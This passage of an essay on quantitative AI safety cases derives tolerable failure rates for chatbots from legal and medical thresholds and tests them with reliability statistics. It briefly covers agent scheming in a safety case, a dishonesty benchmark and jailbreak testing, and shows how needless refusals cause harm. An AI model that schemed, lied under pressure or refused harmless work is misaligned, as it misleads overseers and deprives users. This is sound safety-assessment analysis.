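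Lawyers who favour comparing chatbots to pharmacists note that the system, like the pharmacy in *Happel*, already had the information it needed to give a proper warning. They also see a parallel with *Cottam*, because a warning followed by a dose can make a danger seem under control. They think the chatbot should have refused to suggest a dose, explained why, and told the user how to reach poison control. They don't want chatbots to refuse all questions about drugs, since people would then turn to friends or internet forums. But no published study has measured whether people fare better or worse after a chatbot refuses to answer.

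One objection is that a chatbot can't see how drowsy or intoxicated a customer is. The lawyers reply that we should compare the chatbot with the help the customer would otherwise get, which may be none. That is a good reason to let chatbots discuss medicines, but we can't use it to determine how reliable they need to be.

The rulings don't set an acceptable failure rate either. Each concerns what a pharmacist should have done for a particular customer, given what the pharmacist knew. They are more useful for defining a failure. Following *Happel*, the pharmacy could count as a failure any reply that recommends aspirin to a customer whose account records an aspirin allergy, even if the dose matches the label. Following *Cottam*, it could count a reply that lists some side effects but omits a serious one. Counting these replies would raise *p* without any change in the chatbot, and the pharmacy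 would still have to decide what value of *p* to accept.

Meeting that limit wouldn't excuse the failures that remain. Koopman and Widen point out that courts decide guilt or negligence on the facts of the case, so a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A pharmacist who has given good advice 100,000 times can still be negligent the next time, and the same may be true of a company whose chatbot has an excellent record.

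### Intervening in a danger and creating one

Even a perfectly matched threshold would not show that imposing a risk below it is acceptable, because many legal and medical thresholds determine when someone may act against an existing danger. For example, an English court cannot make a care order if the risk to a child is too low, but that does not permit anyone to expose the child to that much risk.

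Thresholds for intervening can be high because intervention does harm. Szmukler and colleagues cite research on patients in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital. If 1 in 250 of them died by suicide, only about 1 in 100 of those rated "high risk" would do so. Hospitals that detained everyone with that rating would detain about 99 people who would not have died by suicide for each one who would. Rahman and Wolferstan, who was the hospital's lawyer in *Rabone*, warn that trying to protect every suicidal patient will lead to restrictions on more people who don't need them. Improving a chatbot's filter doesn't take away anyone's liberty, so this reason for tolerating risk doesn't apply to the pharmacy.

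Much harm can also occur below a threshold for intervening. HQIP (2018), which commissions reviews of British health care, reports 1,538 suicides in 2015 among people who had been in contact with mental health services in the previous year. Clinicians had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* warns against offering help only to people rated as high risk, because so many people who come to hospital after harming themselves are rated lower.

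The law sometimes lets people impose a small risk on others. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, and one might hit someone once in several thousand years. The House of Lords held that the club could reasonably ignore this risk. A developer might argue that a failure rate of one in a million can be ignored for the same reason.

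The Privy Council rejected such a broad reading in the harbour case. A ship's engineers had carelessly let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. Oil of that type is very hard to ignite on water, so the risk was small. The judges still held the ship's charterer liable, because a reasonable person would ignore a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

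A low failure rate therefore isn't enough. The pharmacy also needs a good reason for not reducing it further, and that reason gets weaker as the service grows. If balls from one cricket ground would injure someone once in 5,000 years, a company with 10,000 identical grounds should expect two injuries a year, and could no longer say that the accident will probably never happen.

Staying within a limit also doesn't settle what a company owes the people it injures. McCarthy argues that someone who imposes a risk must compensate the person harmed, at least in some cases. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) examines the question for activities that are risky but highly beneficial to society, which is how many developers would describe their products.

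### A chatbot held to a 1% limit

Suppose the pharmacy allows its chatbot to give an excessive dose in 1 reply out of 100 because many emergency doctors would accept a 1% miss rate for cardiac events. The current chatbot, at 1 in 25,000, would meet this limit, but so would one that was 250 times worse. If *q* stayed at 1 in 1,000, the worse chatbot would seriously injure 20 of the original pharmacy's customers a year. At the international chain, it would injure 20,000, compared with 80 now.

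These totals don't prove the comparison wrong, because a 1% miss rate produces large totals in medicine too. If American doctors send 5 million chest pain patients home each year, 1% of them is 50,000 people. The important difference is that a patient with chest pain may already have a diseased heart when she arrives, while the customer who asks about paracetamol may be in no danger until the chatbot tells her to take too much.

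A fairer comparison is a question where the chatbot, like a doctor, has to detect an existing danger. Some customers who ask for a heartburn remedy are having a heart attack. If the chatbot recommends an antacid to one of them instead of telling them to get medical help, it makes much the same mistake as a doctor who misses a heart attack. But the 1% threshold still doesn't apply, because doctors accept it for patients whose tests look normal, when keeping them in hospital could do more harm than good. The chatbot hasn't tested anyone, and telling someone to call a doctor is much less harmful than an unnecessary hospital stay.

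In the formula for treatment thresholds, the threshold falls as a false alarm becomes less harmful relative to a missed case. If an unnecessary hospital stay is a hundredth as bad as a missed cardiac event, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%. If an unnecessary call to a doctor is a thousandth as bad, it is about 0.1%. These ratios are invented, and the second would be too low if the pharmacy chain sent so many healthy customers to doctors that people with heart attacks had to wait. Still, the chain would have to justify its own ratio, and it can't do that by citing what doctors accept in an emergency department.

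### What carries over

The heartburn example shows that legal and medical thresholds are most useful for AI when developers are deciding when a chatbot should intervene, whether by displaying a crisis line, sending a user to a doctor or alerting the police. Comparing a missed case with a false alarm applies directly to these decisions. An unneeded crisis banner wastes a few seconds of a user's time, so it should appear even when the probability of danger is very low. A report to the police can seriously harm an innocent person, so it should require a much higher probability.

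AI safety cases can also adopt the practice of setting stricter limits for more severe harms. The pharmacy, for example, can require excessive doses of paracetamol to be much rarer than excessive doses of vitamin C without copying a number from any court.

The rulings on informed consent support a duty to disclose risks that matter to the person, whatever the overall failure rate. A notice saying that the chatbot "can make mistakes" does little to meet that duty. The pharmacy could tell customers that the chatbot sometimes gives doses above the safe maximum and that they should check the packet. If a customer mentions liver disease, the chatbot should add a specific warning about paracetamol, as Maree Whitaker's surgeon should have told her about the danger to her good eye. But disclosure can't replace a limit on the failure rate, because the carer's relative may never see the warning.

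Standards of proof offer a model for deciding how much confidence to require. Massachusetts, for example, requires stronger proof when a commitment can last longer. For a short trial with 1,000 customers, a regulator could similarly accept 95% confidence that *p* is below the limit, but require 99% before the international chain adopts the chatbot. The comparison is only approximate, because a judge's certainty accounts for every reason for doubt, while a statistical confidence level usually accounts only for sampling error.

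The English rule that a family court must ignore unproved suspicions should not carry over to AI safety cases. It exists to protect families, and a chatbot has no comparable claim to protection. Suppose the pharmacy thinks there is a 40% chance that its product data contain an error that would cause an excessive dose in 1 reply out of 10,000. Under the family court's rule, the pharmacy would ignore this suspicion, but in a safety case it adds 0.4/10,000, or 1 in 25,000, to *p*, which doubles the pharmacy's estimate.

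## Working out a limit for a single interaction

A developer that can't copy a limit on *p* from a court or a hospital can work one out from the amount of harm it is prepared to tolerate. The engineer at the gas plant chose a shut-off valve this way, by working back from a tolerated number of deaths. For an AI system, the steps are:

1. Name the harm, and count only cases that a correct reply would have prevented.
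2. Fix the number of such harms to tolerate in a year across all users, and the yearly chance of harm to tolerate for any one user.
3. Decide how much of each figure this type of failure may use up, since other failures can cause the same harm.
4. Divide the first share by the number of exposures in a year and by *q*. Divide the second by the number of exposures that a heavily exposed user has in a year, and again by *q*.
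5. Take the lower of the two results as the limit on *p*.

*N* exposures a year lead to *N* × *p* × *q* expected harms. If the developer tolerates *T* harms a year from this failure, *p* can be at most *T* / (*N* × *q*). If one user has *n* exposures a year and the developer tolerates a yearly chance *R* of harming that user, *p* can be at most *R* / (*n* × *q*). Only the choice of *T* or *R* requires a judgment about values, and a developer can make it with any of the rules that regulators use, such as a fixed ceiling or a comparison with existing services.

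### An example with crisis conversations

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company's chatbot has 10 million conversations a year with users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. A failure is a conversation in which the chatbot doesn't offer crisis resources, and the harm is a serious injury or death that the offer would have prevented. The company estimates that *q* is 1 in 1,000. It will tolerate one such harm a year across all users, and a one-in-a-million chance of harm a year for any one user. An at-risk user has 100 of these conversations a year.

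- Limit from the total: 1 / (10,000,000 × 1/1,000) = 1 in 10,000.
- Limit from the individual risk: (1/1,000,000) / (100 × 1/1,000) = 1 in 100,000.

The individual limit is stricter, so it determines the limit for a single interaction. If every user has 100 conversations, the service has 100,000 users, and one harm a year among them would give each user an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times what the company tolerates for an individual. At the stricter limit, the company should expect 100 failures a year and one harm every ten years.

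The definition of failure has to match the estimate of *q*. The Ash chatbot's failure rate of at least 0.56% is 560 times the limit here, but one of its three failures involved a user who had received crisis resources a week earlier. Failing to provide them again was probably far less dangerous than failing to provide them to someone who had never seen them. A company that counts such cases as failures should use a lower *q*, which allows a higher *p*. It could also set one limit for mild failures and a stricter one for serious failures.

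This calculation assigns all the harm the company tolerates to a single type of failure. If the company expects the same harm from three other types of failure, such as replies that describe methods of self-harm, and gives each of the four an equal share, the limit falls to 1 in 400,000.

### How far the answer moves

Changing *q* and the number of conversations, with everything else as before, gives these limits on *p*:

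| Chance that a failure leads to harm (*q*) | 10 million conversations a year | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The strictest limit in the table is 100,000 times lower than the loosest, and most of that range comes from *q*. Volume makes no difference up to 100 million conversations a year, because the individual limit applies. Above that, the limit from the total is stricter, and each doubling of traffic halves the permitted *p*. This threshold is the same for every value of *q* because both formulas divide by *q*.

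A growing company may object that a service with 100 times as many users does 100 times as much good and should be allowed more harm in total. But if the tolerated total rises in proportion to the number of users, the limit per interaction never becomes stricter, and the company could harm any number of people as long as it had enough users. Whether that is acceptable is a long-standing dispute about societal risk that arithmetic can't settle.

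The limit depends as much on the number of conversations per user as on *q*. For someone who has 1,000 crisis conversations a year, the individual limit is one in a million. The company could apply that limit to everyone, or it could lower *q* for its heaviest users by giving them extra protection, such as contact from a trained person.

### When nobody knows q

Few developers will have a good estimate of *q*, because they seldom learn what users did after a conversation. The most cautious assumption is that every failure causes the harm, so *q* is 1. In the crisis example, this makes the limit 1 in 100 million, or one failure in ten years. The assumption is reasonable when the failure practically is the harm, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records. For missed crisis messages, meeting the limit would require a reliability that no chatbot is likely to reach.

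The company can put an upper bound on *q* by following up on past failures. If it traced 3,000 users after a failure and found that none were harmed, it could be 95% confident that *q* was below about 1 in 1,000 for failures of that kind. But a chatbot that meets the limit produces only 100 failures a year, so collecting 3,000 would take 30 years. The company would have to use failures of earlier, less reliable versions or pool its records with those of other companies, and argue that those failures were about as dangerous as the current chatbot's.

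Expert estimates are easier to get, but they are easily combined wrongly. Suppose the company trusts two experts equally, and one puts *q* at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. The expected number of harms depends on the ordinary average of the two, about 1 in 200, so the limit should be about 1 in 500,000. If the company instead used 1 in 1,000, which is midway between the estimates in orders of magnitude, the limit would be five times too high.

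The company can also calculate how low *q* would have to be for its present chatbot to pass. If the chatbot fails in 1 conversation out of 10,000, it meets the individual limit only if *q* is at most 1 in 10,000. Clinicians may find it easier to judge whether that value is believable than to estimate *q* from scratch. Until there is better evidence, the safest policy is to use the highest value of *q* they consider plausible and relax the limit if follow-up shows that value was too high.

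### The harm from needless refusals

Refusals can also do harm, so the same calculation needs to include them. A chatbot that refused every request would meet any limit that counted only harmful replies.

Suppose the crisis chatbot currently fails in 1 conversation out of 50,000, and a stricter filter would cut this to 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million conversations a year, the filter would prevent 100 failures and therefore 0.1 harms. It would also make the chatbot needlessly break off 1 in 100 conversations, or 100,000 a year. If each needless refusal had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the same harm, the refusals would cancel the benefit. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, they would cause one harm a year, ten times as many as the filter prevented.

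A needless refusal should therefore count as a separate failure type, with its own *p*, *q* and share of the tolerated total. Nobody has a good estimate of that *q*. In the example, though, the filter causes 1,000 needless refusals for each failure it prevents, so it does net good only if a needless refusal is less than a thousandth as dangerous as a missed crisis. Showing a crisis banner while the conversation continues would avoid much of this trade-off.

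### Dividing a limit between sub-claims

Published safety cases for AI rarely show how to divide a tolerated risk among different failures. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The safety case's top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

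Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. Taken literally, this definition excludes an accident that injures a single worker.

Barrett and colleagues split the risk equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't, assigning 1 in 20,000 to each. They then split the share for harm without malice equally between scheming by the agent and its mistakes, assigning 1 in 40,000 to each.

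Adding the shares gives an upper bound even if the causes are connected, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The sum is too low only if a route to harm is missing from every branch. To prevent this, Barrett and colleagues assign each route to exactly one branch, using the dominant cause when there are several. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases, such as when an employee asks for dangerous code and an agent makes it worse by mistake.

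These numbers have little justification so far. Barrett and colleagues have not derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed how confident anyone could be in it, and they list this as an open weakness. They divide scheming further, into harm through the robots' code and harm from the agent's direct actions on the company's systems, but they don't say how to split the 1 in 40,000 limit between the two. Their draft claim for the robots' code already uses the full limit, which leaves nothing for direct actions, and they say this claim also needs more justification. The safety case is a draft for deciding whether to fund further work, and RobotCorp could not use it to justify deployment.

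Dividing the total risk equally is a natural starting point but often wasteful. If reducing mistakes costs RobotCorp much more than reducing the risk of scheming by the same amount, the company could meet the same total more cheaply by giving mistakes a larger share. But it should set the total before dividing it, because otherwise the total could be the sum of whatever risks its engineers find convenient.

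RobotCorp's target covers a whole deployment, so converting it to a limit per task requires the number of tasks and a value for *q*. To use invented figures, if the agent carried out 100,000 tasks in three months and 1 in 10,000 of its mistakes led to unacceptable harm, the 1 in 40,000 share would allow a mistake in 1 in 400,000 tasks.

The target also covers only one company's risk. If 10,000 companies used agents that just met it, together they should expect one unacceptable harm every three months. No single customer can control that total, and the supplier's safety case may not address it. Barrett and colleagues considered relying on Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming, but it concerned "severe harm". Barrett and colleagues take that to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's figure. They want model developers to give customers data on how a model fails, so that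 each customer can work out its own risk.

### xAI's answer rate and dishonesty rate

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has published numerical conditions for deploying a model. In the framework that xAI (2025) updated in December of that year, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Neither number appears in the current version, which took effect on June 30, 2026. In it, xAI (2026) promises to apply acceptance criteria and safety margins to each major risk but gives no values for them.

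The 1 in 20 was a rate per demand, measured on test questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) similarly reports the share of requests for help with serious crimes that the model answered when it should have refused. Such a rate doesn't reflect how many restricted queries real users send or how often an answer leads to harm. Suppose users send 100,000 restricted queries a year, and a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that the answers lead to an attack. At 1 in 20, the model would answer 5,000 of them, so *q* could be at most 1 in 50 million. xAI gave no estimate of *q* alongside its limit, so readers can't tell whether 1 in 20 was too loose or too strict.

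One argument for the limit is that an attacker may need several answers. xAI restricts information on several steps towards a weapon, including planning and obtaining materials. If an attack needed five restricted answers and the model had an independent 1 in 20 chance of giving each one, someone who asked each question once would have a 1 in 3.2 million chance of getting all five. But attackers can rephrase and try again, and with 20 independent attempts at each question, that chance rises to about 11%.

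It also matters whether the test includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limits, complains that xAI didn't specify this. The LessWrong copy adds that xAI didn't say whether it had met the 1 in 20 limit, and calls both thresholds nearly meaningless. The limit also ignored needless refusals. xAI's internal test set included harmless queries, but the published limit covered only restricted ones, so a model that refused everything would have passed.

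The limit on dishonesty is even harder to connect to a harm. xAI used it for the risk of losing control of a model, and acknowledged that the exact scenarios are speculative. Nobody can estimate the chance that one lie on MASK leads to a loss of control, or say how many real situations resemble the test, so the derivation can't produce 1 in 2 or any other number. A limit like this could at most prompt further investigation, and xAI didn't apply it consistently even for that purpose. It argued that the MASK results for its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, although its framework included no exception for such models.

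xAI isn't alone in leaving this link out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the policies of 12 AI companies and scored every one below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They want companies to state a tolerated probability and severity of harm first, and then to show with a model of the risk that meeting their test thresholds keeps it within that limit.

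They also argue that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. By that argument, xAI's old numbers had some value despite their poor basis, because critics could point out what was wrong with them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice calls for clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. xAI's new framework uses the Code's terms, but readers can't measure anything against the framework.

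### Failure budgets per 1,000 requests

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) proposes giving every use of an AI system a "failure budget", the largest number of failures it may have per 1,000 requests. The count is weighted by severity, with a critical failure counting as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The last column below shows what each budget would allow if all the failures were critical.

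| Type of use | Example | Budget per 1,000 requests | Critical failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Medical triage | 1 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 | 1 in 600 |
| Internal productivity | Document summaries | 20 | 1 in 150 |
| Experimental | Research prototypes | 100 | 1 in 30 |

Even the strictest budget, 1 failure in 3,000, is about 33 times looser than the limit in the crisis example. Under that budget, the chatbot in the example would fail more than 3,300 times and cause about three harms a year, compared with one harm every ten years at the limit.

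The budgets also don't depend on how many people use the system. If the pharmacy's chatbot counts as customer-facing and an excessive dose as a critical failure, the budget allows an excessive dose in 1 of every 600 replies. At that rate, the original pharmacy, with 2 million replies a year, would seriously injure about three customers a year. The international chain, with 2 billion replies a year, would seriously injure about 3,300 and still be within budget.

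The weights also vary very little with severity. One critical failure uses as much of the budget as six trivial ones, whereas the aviation limits become 100 times stricter with each step in severity. Bajaj says that the strictest budget is consistent with financial regulation and applies to uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, but doesn't derive it from a tolerated number of harms. The worked example also contains an error. Five weighted failures in 100,000 credit decisions use 5% of the budget by the paper's formula, but Bajaj reports 50% and a warning.

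The proposal gets some of the procedure right. It allows the same model to have different limits in different uses, and Bajaj wants legal, product and engineering teams to agree on the limit before anyone chooses a model. A company could keep that process and replace the fixed budgets with limits derived from its own volume and *q*.

### One requester in a million

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some especially dangerous tasks even if only one requester in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the result to harm others. These figures are the share of requesters who would cause harm, so they are not limits on *p*, which is how often the model does something it shouldn't.

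The reasoning resembles a doctor's threshold for treatment, with the share of requesters who would misuse an answer in place of the probability of disease. If the harm each misuser would do is a million times the benefit to each other requester, Claude should refuse when more than about one requester in a million would misuse the answer. If the harm is only ten times the benefit, Claude should answer unless more than about 1 in 11 would misuse it.

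When Claude should refuse a request, the failure probability *p* is how often it answers anyway. Suppose a million people each make a dangerous request once, one of them intends to misuse the answer, and Claude wrongly answers 1 request in 1,000. About 1,000 people get an answer, and the chance that the dangerous person is among them is 1 in 1,000. The share of harmful users is therefore part of *q*. If one requester in a million would misuse an answer and 1 in 10 of those would succeed, *q* is 1 in 10 million. The true value of *q* is probably higher, because someone determined to do harm will keep asking after a refusal, while most other people will give up.

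A rule that refuses 999,999 harmless people to stop one dangerous person makes sense only when the harm is enormous or the others lose very little by being refused. Anthropic therefore treats unhelpfulness as a real downside. A customer who asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child may in rare cases intend harm, but is far more often a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets, and a refusal could delay treatment. The chatbot should tell the customer to call poison control at once, which helps the parent and gives a poisoner nothing useful.

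## Showing that a deployed system meets its limit

The company with the crisis chatbot worked out a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 conversations. It now needs evidence that the chatbot meets this limit, and the simplest is a long series of test conversations without a failure.

### What a run without failures proves

The chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even a bad chatbot will sometimes get through a test by luck. A developer who wants 95% confidence accepts a 5% chance of this, so the upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

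(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in a billion about 3 billion. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 5% is the chance that a chatbot exactly at the limit would pass the test. Readers can easily mistake it for the chance that a chatbot is over the limit despite having passed, but that chance also depends on how good the chatbot was likely to be before anyone tested it.

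A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A chatbot that fails once in 200,000 conversations fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

### When some of the tests fail

A developer can allow a few failures if it runs more trials. For a limit of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, the numbers are:

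| Failures in the test | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 1.7 million |

A good system is more likely to pass the longer test. The chatbot that fails once in 200,000 conversations has about a 76% chance of finishing 1.7 million trials with ten failures or fewer. But the developer has to choose the row before testing starts. If the developer could keep adding trials after each failure until the result looked good enough, a bad chatbot would have several chances to pass.

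*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a looser limit but a higher required confidence. A car component looks for stop signs in camera images, and it fails if it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car that it might be wrong. The limit is 1 failure in 500 images, at 99.99% confidence, and the developer tests the component on 100,000 images that each contain a stop sign. A component exactly at the limit would fail on 200 of them on average. To pass, the component must fail on fewer than 149, because one that doesn't meet the limit could fail fewer than 200 times by luck.

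### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 explain why nobody can demonstrate the reliability that aviation demands by running the software alone. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for some time without failing. For this observer, the program has a 50% chance of running at least that long again before it fails. To have a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must therefore first see a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years.

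Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on a test bench would take 1.1 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system whose engineers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third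 of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The same difficulty arises with automated cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

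A chatbot is much easier to test than an aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception, noting that a system that receives one input a month in use, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach their target in 16 days. They added that a tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs one minute to judge a reply, testing a limit of 1 in 100,000 is feasible, since judging the 300,000 replies required would take about two and a half years of full-time work. A limit of one in a billion would require three billion replies and 25,000 years of work, so testing it directly isn't feasible even if the software answers in a second.

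### Adding what engineers already know

Developers usually know before testing how they trained the model, what the filter does and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. The assessor first specifies a prior distribution, which is how probable they think each possible value of *p* is before testing. But few people can honestly supply a whole distribution, and one chosen for convenience can make a system look safer than it is.

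As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains, conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 80% confident that *p* is at most one in a million." The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior gives an 80% chance that *p* is exactly one in a million and a 20% chance that it is just above 1 in 100,000. After 173,000 clean trials, the good chatbot had an 84% chance of producing that record and the bad one about 18%. The probability that the chatbot meets the limit is therefore (0.8 × 0.84) / (0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.18), or about 95%. Other starting points give:

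| Confidence before testing that *p* is at most one in a million | Clean trials needed to be 95% sure that *p* is at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

Prior evidence can save a lot of testing, but an assessor who starts out doubtful needs more trials than the rule of three suggests. Prior evidence also can't turn a short test into strong evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who wants to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe that conclusion before testing starts.

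The initial confidence therefore needs its own evidence, and a good track record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a development method has worked in all *n* previous projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. Even that figure assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a new generation of AI models.

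### Tests that fail together

The calculations so far assume the trials are independent. Suppose the crisis chatbot's developer reaches 300,000 trials by sending it 10,000 opening messages 30 times each. If the chatbot either always fails on a message or never does, the repeats add no information. The developer has only 10,000 independent trials, and a run with no failures shows *p* is below about 1 in 3,300 rather than 1 in 100,000.

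Repeating a message usually adds some information. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per message and *ρ* is the correlation between two results for the same message, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With 30 repeats and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 trials give as much information as about 77,000 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 26,000. Repeating a message, as Broadwater did, is a good way to find out whether the model occasionally fails on it, but 300,000 different messages give a much tighter bound on the average failure rate.

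Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao mention an automated car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions, and software whose internal state becomes corrupted after one error. Counting whole conversations as trials accounts for errors that spread from one reply to the next, but not for a faulty update that affects every conversation at once.

Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who aren't sure that the trials are independent. In some cases, assuming independence does no harm. In others, the assessor needs enough confidence before testing starts, because otherwise good results will eventually lower their confidence in the system. This can happen because a very long run without failures could mean either that the system almost never fails or that it fails in long bursts and none has begun yet. Salako and Zhao also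 found cases in which a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would, perhaps because isolated failures are evidence against bursts.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

A failure rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the test inputs follow the operational profile, the mix of inputs the system receives once deployed. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the proportions will report 86%. Neither tester made a mistake in running the test, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%.

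Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can describe the inputs of a complex system perfectly, so any measured failure rate only approximates the real one. A chatbot's inputs also change over time, as users learn what it is good for, current events prompt new questions, and people who want harmful answers look for questions that produce them.

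Wiesbrock's September 2026 report proposes writing the profile down as a model. Engineers list everything that can occur in the system's surroundings and its important properties, then divide all possible situations into classes. They estimate how often each property occurs and how the properties depend on each other. For example, snow is more likely when it is cold. An algorithm calculates the probability of each class from these estimates, and testers draw test cases in those proportions. They can instead re-weight the results of an existing test set if it includes cases from every class that matters.

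Suppose the pharmacy also adopts a limit of 1 in 100,000 and tests its chatbot on 250,000 questions about tablets and 250,000 about liquid medicines for children. The chatbot gives no excessive doses for tablets and ten for liquids, a rate of 1 in 25,000 for liquids. If liquids make up 10% of real questions, re-weighting gives an estimated overall rate of 1 in 250,000, which is within the limit. If they make up 60% during a winter flu outbreak, the estimate is about 1 in 42,000, which exceeds it. Re-weighting doesn't remove the uncertainty in the test results. By the rule of three, the rate for tablets could be as high as 1 in 83,000, so the pharmacy hasn't shown that it meets the limit even when liquids make up only 10% of questions.

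The classes also make it possible to find failures that don't show up in an average. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may overlook a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It overlooks light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but dark-skinned people face twice the permitted risk. Testing each group separately solves this, but ten groups need ten times as many trials.

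Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on railways, where engineers can list the signals, curves and weather fairly completely. Listing the possible inputs is harder for language. Ideally, the chance of failure would be the same throughout each class, but Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly ever achieve this systematically. For chatbots, Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so classes based on subject alone would be far too broad. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in image classifiers by combining the operational profile with measurements of how often small changes to an input produce a wrong answer.

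Replaying real conversations avoids having to model the profile. Williams and colleagues did this, and their forecasts for new ChatGPT models were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. A developer who expects errors of that size could aim for a limit five times stricter, which would take 1.5 million trials without a failure instead of 300,000. The study's worst forecast was about 20 times too low, so a fivefold margin would sometimes be too small.

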